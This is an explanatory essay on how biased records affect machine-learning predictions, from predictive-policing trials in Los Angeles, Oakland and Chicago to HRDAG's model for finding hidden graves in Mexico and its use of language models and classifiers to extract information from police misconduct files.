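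Brantingham and colleagues had data from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Each day the researchers chose at random between a map from the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later tested and one from a human crime analyst. The officers did not know which one they had. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

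The racial mix of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day, with differences well within what chance would produce. Total arrests in the divisions did not change significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
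|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(Brantingham and colleagues scaled up the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood, where it had fewer days.)

They attributed the doubling to the larger number of reported crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions.

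This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not noticeably change the racial mix of arrests. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm's forecasts were unbiased, because the analysts may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were systemically biased to begin with. Adjusting for reported crime doesn't help, because the dispute is about how completely those reports cover crime. The analysts' boxes also had only 169 arrests in total, so the test within the boxes could have missed a moderate difference. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the algorithm. A report in the AI Incident Database identifies the researchers as PredPol's founders, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

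The trial did measure deterrence, which Lum and Isaac's simulation left out. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, though the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Fewer crimes mean fewer records, which works against the feedback loop. In the two-district example, a 7.4 percent fall would reduce A's 70 records to about 65 and the ratio from 3.5:1 to 3.2:1, so the bias would still grow, but more slowly.

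The Los Angeles and Oakland findings are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of data. The Los Angeles forecasts used a few types of reported property crime. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue, and Lum and Isaac's Oakland data were largely of that kind.

### Predicting who will be shot

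A study from Chicago challenges the general argument more seriously, because its model used arrest records and still got average risks right for different racial groups. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) predicted who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting. Most shootings in Chicago lead to no arrest, so a model that predicted arrests would partly predict whom the police decide to pursue.

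Police discretion has much less effect on that outcome. Most people with gunshot wounds get medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report firearm injuries to the police. In the formula, the coverage rate for the outcome is close to 1 for every group.

Heller and colleagues built the model from 20 years of police records on almost 644,000 people, using more than 1,400 variables that covered their demographics, arrests and victimisation, and the histories of people involved in the same incidents. They tested it on an 18-month period excluded from the training data. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (almost 17 percent) became shooting victims, a rate 106 times that of the average Chicagoan. Police data over-represent Black residents, but the model did not overestimate their average risk, though it somewhat overestimated the risk for Hispanic men near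 the top of the ranking.

Biased inputs don't always produce biased predictions. If the outcome is recorded about equally well for everyone, a model can learn how well an arrest record predicts risk for each group. Ball's warning applies most strongly when the recorded outcome itself depends on what the police chose to look for, as it did in Oakland.

The gaps in the records still affected the Chicago model. It could only score people with at least one arrest, or two reported victimisations, in the previous 50 months, so a third of the eventual victims had no score. The model covered 78 percent of the Black men who were later shot, but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. Heller and colleagues also warn that correct group averages don't guarantee that the model ranks individuals correctly. They recommend using the scores to offer social services and argue against using them to target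 policing.

### Harm from the model's design

Ball and Lum mostly attribute the problem to the data. In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that this understates the responsibility of the model's designers, because some designs do more harm than others with the same data. Hooker's examples are the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record. Both can affect the model's accuracy for groups with few examples in the data.

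In predictive policing, too, flagging only the top-ranked squares is a design choice. In the two-district example, that choice made the ratio grow when it would otherwise have stayed stable. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crime was spread at random over an artificial city. Police went to the ten top-ranked regions each day, and after 48 days clear hotspots had formed. When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, no hotspots formed. They blamed the model's assumptions, while Semsar and colleagues suspect the limit of ten regions. Under either explanation, the system produced a bias that was not in the original data.

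Lum had already conceded something close to this in the FAQs, where she wrote that even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once police started using the algorithm. So the claim that biased data lead to biased predictions is true but incomplete, because a badly designed system can also create the biased data.

Hooker adds that changing a model's design can be less of a burden than collecting complete data. This is attractive for policing, where, as Price pointed out, complete data would require more surveillance. A department could spread its patrols more widely, or leave crimes that officers discover on patrol out of the training data. Either change could weaken the feedback loop, but neither would show how many offences went unrecorded in district B.

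### Predictive policing in 2026

Stand-alone forecasting products have largely receded in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026). Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking has since absorbed its clients and made prediction part of a wider set of police products. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but not forecasts of where crime will occur, like those in the Oakland study. Predictive policing also continues with new kinds of data. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) describes the US Department of Homeland Security using bank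 records to choose which drivers to pull over.

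## When Ball and Price think machine learning is worth using

HRDAG uses machine learning in much of its work, so Ball and Price don't think biased data always rule it out. They judge whether to use it by what happens when a model is wrong and who bears the consequences. Price's 2023 talk, "What is the Cost of Being Wrong?", started from a remark credited to the statistician George Box, that all models are wrong but some are useful. According to the summary on WiDS Worldwide, she asked where machine learning is most useful and where it poses the most risk of harm.

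A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a prediction that something is there when it isn't, and a false negative is the reverse. Shein reports that Ball described both errors in predictive policing in his 2018 keynote. A false positive can lead the police to over-police a neighbourhood, so that residents feel harassed and trust the police less. A false negative can mean that the police respond too slowly to a real crime, which also harms residents.

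Price compared predictive policing with the search for hidden graves in Mexico. "When we get it wrong in Mexico, we're inefficiently using our resources," The Stanford Daily quotes her as saying in 2020. When predictive policing goes wrong, she said, it harms marginalised people who are already over-policed. She also argued that only the graves model improved on the status quo.

Her comparison works for false positives but leaves out false negatives. If the model gives a low score to a county that has graves, searchers may go elsewhere, leaving families still waiting for their relatives' remains. Those families are no better able to bear the harm than the residents of an over-policed neighbourhood. The better argument for the graves model is that searchers without one would also have to skip most counties.

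The costs also determine how confident a prediction should be before anyone acts on it. Let p be the probability that a county has a grave, F the cost of a wasted search and M the cost of missing a grave. A search is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a grave is nine times as bad as a wasted search, any county with more than a 10 percent chance of containing one is worth searching. The police should wait for a probability of 90 percent if a wrongful intervention is nine times as bad as a missed crime. This rule comes from ordinary decision theory, not from Ball or Price, but it shows a limit of their test because it only works if the estimated probability is about right. Acting on an uncertain prediction is more reasonable when errors do little harm, but the prediction may still be biased.

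### Hidden graves in Mexico

Between 2006 and September 2019, Mexican officials found more than 3,000 hidden graves and nearly 5,000 bodies. HRDAG worked with Data Cívica, a Mexican nonprofit, and the human rights programme at the Universidad Iberoamericana on a model that ranks counties (*municipios*) by how likely they are to have such graves. Meltis, Ruiz and Ball explain how it works in *New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico*.

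For each year, the researchers gave every county one of three values. A county where the press had reported a grave got a 1. They gave a 0 to 100 counties where they judged from context that the chance of a grave was close to zero. All the other counties got a −1, meaning that nobody knew whether there was a grave, and the researchers used the model to estimate probabilities for these. They then added geographic, social and demographic variables for each county, along with measures of violence.

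The model is a *random forest*, which builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree sorts counties by a series of questions about the variables. The researchers trained the model on a randomly chosen half of the counties with known values and tested it on the other half. They did this 1,000 times, each with a new random split, because the result of a single split could be luck.

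For 2015, Meltis and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted the counties with graves in 355 of the 1,000 runs, with no false positives. Ball said in 2018 that over four years of data the predictions were perfect more than a third of the time. That is a good result, but HRDAG has also described the model in stronger terms. HRDAG's *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico* (2017) announced an earlier version and claimed that it made no false positives or false negatives. HRDAG's *Mexico* page still says that for many years the model "predicts perfectly" where graves are found, although 645 of the 1,000 runs for 2015 were not perfect.

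The test was also easier than it sounds. Only the 100 counties that the researchers had chosen as safe could produce a false positive, and each test half included about 50 of them. The model therefore had to separate counties with reported graves from counties where hardly anyone would expect one. Most of Mexico's more than 2,000 counties are somewhere between these two groups.

### Counties that nobody has searched

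Ball and Price's own argument applies to this model. A county gets a 1 only if it has a grave, someone finds it and a journalist reports it. If searchers and journalists mostly work in certain kinds of county, the model will learn what those counties are like. The test half of the data has the same gap, so even 1,000 perfect runs wouldn't reveal it. Ball acknowledged the general point in 2018, when he said these models are good at predicting things "like the things they were trained on".

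A county whose graves are unlike the known ones could therefore get a low score. If the low score keeps people from searching there, no new data will correct it. Searches in high-scoring counties will add more graves of the familiar kind to the data. This is the same feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland.

The researchers dealt with part of the problem by assuming from the start that many graves were undocumented and treating a county without reports as unknown. The Oakland algorithm had no category for unknown areas, so an area with few recorded crimes got a low forecast. But treating missing reports as unknown doesn't help if the reported graves are unrepresentative of the rest.

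After publishing their first predictions, they also received information from state and local prosecutors about graves found in 2015 and 2016. It confirmed graves in several counties that had high scores but no press reports, including Lázaro Cárdenas in Michoacán and San Fernando in Tamaulipas, which both scored above 80 percent. Meltis and colleagues wrote that this "proved that our model works".

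The confirmation of a few counties is the best evidence for the model, because the first version had not used the prosecutors' data. But calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many high-scoring counties had no official grave and how many official graves were in low-scoring counties. Prosecutors may also miss the same places that journalists miss.

When the researchers added the official data to the model, some scores changed noticeably. For 2016, Españita in Tlaxcala rose from 75 to 92 percent, and Mazatlán in Sinaloa fell from 93 to 78 percent. Both still look worth searching, but the scores depend on who reported the graves.

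HRDAG has written that a more intensive search might find a grave in a county with a high score and no known grave. Meltis and colleagues wrote that such a county must have a grave that is either missing from their database or undiscovered. They left out the possibility that the model is wrong. If finding a grave confirms the model and finding none is a reason to search harder, no result can count against the model. A fairer test would be to search some high-scoring and some low-scoring counties equally hard and compare the results. HRDAG does not appear to have published such a test.

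The model can still help set priorities. Families use the predictions to decide where to search and to persuade officials to help, and Ball said maps of the probabilities attract press attention. A ranking that puts some counties with graves near the top is useful for these purposes even if it misses others. But nobody should take a low score as evidence that a county has no graves.

Counties are also too large to search in full, so Meltis and colleagues asked families' associations and others for information about terrain, roads and rivers near known graves. Amnesty International's *On the Path to Proving Our Model* (2023) describes later work by Data Cívica, the Universidad Iberoamericana and other partners, who used geospatial technology to mark out potential search areas within a northwestern state.

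### Finding and reading documents

HRDAG uses much of its machine learning for a more modest purpose: finding and reading documents that already exist. HRDAG's *Using Machine Learning to Help Human Rights Investigators Sift Massive Datasets* describes a model that searched hundreds of thousands of text messages, most of them irrelevant to the crime, from perpetrators' phones. Investigators can check such a model's predictions by reading the messages.

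A model's *precision* is the share of its positive answers that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. False positives lower precision and false negatives lower recall. Improving one measure often makes the other worse, so the choice between them depends on which error does more harm.

In Louisiana, the Innocence Project New Orleans wanted the names of police officers mentioned in its wrongful conviction files. Ibrahim and Shah, in *Using large language models for structured information extraction*, first tried a simple pattern search for titles such as "Detective" followed by a name. On police reports, its precision was 0.85 but its recall was only 0.52. They cared more about recall because they could later remove many wrong names by checking a statewide police database, but could not recover missed names. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives recall twice the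 weight of precision, a language model scored 0.86 on police reports and 0.81 on court transcripts, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the pattern search.

Ibrahim and Passmore (2024), in *Improving LLM-driven information extraction*, compared newer models on the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it processed every page separately, with a recall of 0.93. Two Mixtral models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, reached 0.76 and 0.69. The quality of the text extracted from the documents affected the results. Some smaller models produced hundreds of false positives.

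HRDAG made the opposite choice in California, where a 2018 law opened many records of police misconduct and use of force to the public. In August 2025, HRDAG and its partners launched a searchable database of millions of pages, which HRDAG describes in *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025). Language models extract dates and incident types from the files, help group documents about the same incident, rank search results and flag private information.

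HRDAG data scientist Tarak Shah explains in the group's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) that the team put precision ahead of recall because it considered incorrect outputs very damaging. Researchers annotated a sample of documents by hand and revised the models until they met the team's standard. Shah doesn't give the resulting scores.

Precision is a sensible priority when an error could attach an allegation to the wrong officer. Recall matters more for private information, because missing the name of a sexual assault survivor harms the survivor, while a needless redaction only inconveniences a reader. Shah says that agencies often failed to remove such details themselves, so it would be useful to know how many the models missed.

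### A small classifier for 2.8 million pages

*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) gives much fuller error measures for one task on the California files. Andrews is a research fellow at the Global Rights Innovation Lab Clinic, an HRDAG partner. The task was to find the first page of each notice telling an officer that he or she was under investigation. These notices are useful because they give the investigation's start date and the original allegations, but they are often inside a long scanned file.

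Running a large language model on every page would have cost too much. Andrews's team instead used two language models and human reviewers to label 1,648 pages, 291 of them notices, and trained a one-megabyte classifier on the labels. The classifier adds up weights for words and phrases and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The phrase "you are the subject" raises the score and "you are a witness" lowers it, so people can see why a page got its score.

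For the final test, the team trained the classifier on 1,186 pages labelled by a language model and tested it on 462 other pages that humans had reviewed. Its recall was 0.927 and its precision 0.727. Together with the other published measures, these figures imply that it found 101 of 109 notices and raised 38 false alarms. Users can change the balance by moving the *threshold*, the score above which a page counts as a notice:

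| Use | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a comprehensive dataset | about 0.42 | 0.954 | 0.689 |
| Human review | about 0.52 | 0.917 | 0.752 |
| Automated extraction by a language model | about 0.63 | 0.807 | 0.880 |

The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A lower threshold makes sense for human review, because a reviewer can dismiss a wrong page in a second, but a missed page is lost from the record. Automated extraction costs money for every page, which favours a higher threshold.

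In the full collection of about 2.8 million pages, 91.4 percent scored below 0.1 and about 1,600 scored above 0.9. That leaves roughly 241,000 uncertain pages for people or larger models to examine.

The error rates may differ in the full collection because the labelled pages were not a random sample. The team deliberately favoured pages with words such as "notice" and "complaint", and Andrews warns that the results describe only the labelled pages. Notices were 24 percent of the test set but are rare in the collection. If only 1 percent of all pages are notices and the classifier makes errors at the same rates, then in 10,000 pages it would find 93 of the 100 notices but also flag about 1,070 other pages, so its precision would be 8 percent. The real precision should be higher, since most ordinary pages look less like notices than the sampled ones did. The team would need to check a random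 sample to measure it.

### Correct reading and complete records

All of these measures compare a model's output with documents. The coverage rate compares records with events, and it can be low even when a model reads every document correctly. If police officers seriously injure 100 people and their departments release files on 60 of the cases, a model with a recall of 0.93 will find about 56 of them. A perfect model would find all 60, but the other 40 would still be missing, and the files would still contain the departments' own version of what happened.

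HRDAG looks for missing files separately, by comparing the cases it has extracted with California's state databases on use of force, deaths in custody and civilian complaints. If an incident is in a state database but not in the released files, the coalition can ask the agency for the file. Shah adds that the overlap between sources can help estimate how many incidents are unreported, as in HRDAG's work on police killings. List dependence is a serious concern here too, because a department that conceals an incident from the state will probably not release a file on it either.

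### Language models and the Technology Freedom Cooperative

Ball is enthusiastic about what language models can do for this kind of work. In an August 2026 interview with Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2026, *'Technology Freedom Cooperative' To Build Infrastructure for Human Rights and Justice Groups*), he described cases in which courts order the police to release hundreds or thousands of hours of body-camera footage. Models can identify officers and particular kinds of events, then link them across videos and written reports. Defence lawyers can use the results to show that police statements are untrue. Ball said there is "not enough human attention on the planet" to do all this by hand.

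He gave no error rates, but this use does well when judged by the harm its errors could do. A lawyer can watch a clip before relying on it, so a false positive wastes a few minutes. Missing a clip could hurt a defendant far more, but without the model, probably nobody would have watched it. The footage doesn't have to be complete, because one clip can be enough to disprove a specific claim.

Ball also expects harmful uses. He said that Palantir, a data analysis company, was already doing "horrible things", but that people working for justice can use similar technology for good.

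The interview was about the Technology Freedom Cooperative, which HRDAG launched on 4 August 2026 with Data Cívica, the Invisible Institute in Chicago, Innocence & Justice Louisiana and Kilómetro Cero in Puerto Rico. According to HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026), the cooperative's purposes are to prevent data loss, run and evaluate AI models on hardware it owns, and train its members. Ball told Hendrix that the cooperative could not afford to train its own models. It had three machines for running existing ones, and he hoped to have five by the end of the year. About 20 servers in several countries hold encrypted copies of members' files.

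The main motive is to depend less on large companies. Ball writes in HRDAG's *Building the Technology Freedom Cooperative* that he became more worried in February 2025, when the United States imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court. News agencies later reported that Microsoft had closed the chief prosecutor's account, which Microsoft disputes. Ball fears that human rights groups could lose their files and AI tools in the same way.

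This concern is separate from the argument about biased data. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep sensitive files private and keep using the model whatever a company decides. But running it locally doesn't change the model's training data or fill the gaps in the police files. It does make evaluation easier, because the organisation can keep one version of the model and repeat its tests. It can also mean using a less accurate model. In the 2024 comparison, the better of the two Mixtral models missed 24 percent of officers' names, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 7 percent. Newer models may have narrowed that difference, and the cooperative's members will be able to test this on their own documents.

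Neither Ball nor Price appears to have publicly applied the data argument to language models trained on web text. Ball (2026) wrote in *Who Is Missing From the Data?* that "every dataset carries the imprint of how it was collected", but he was discussing people missing from records of violence, as he was in his September interview with Stattr@k. He talked with Hendrix about the uses of language models and who controls them, but did not mention bias in the text they learn from.
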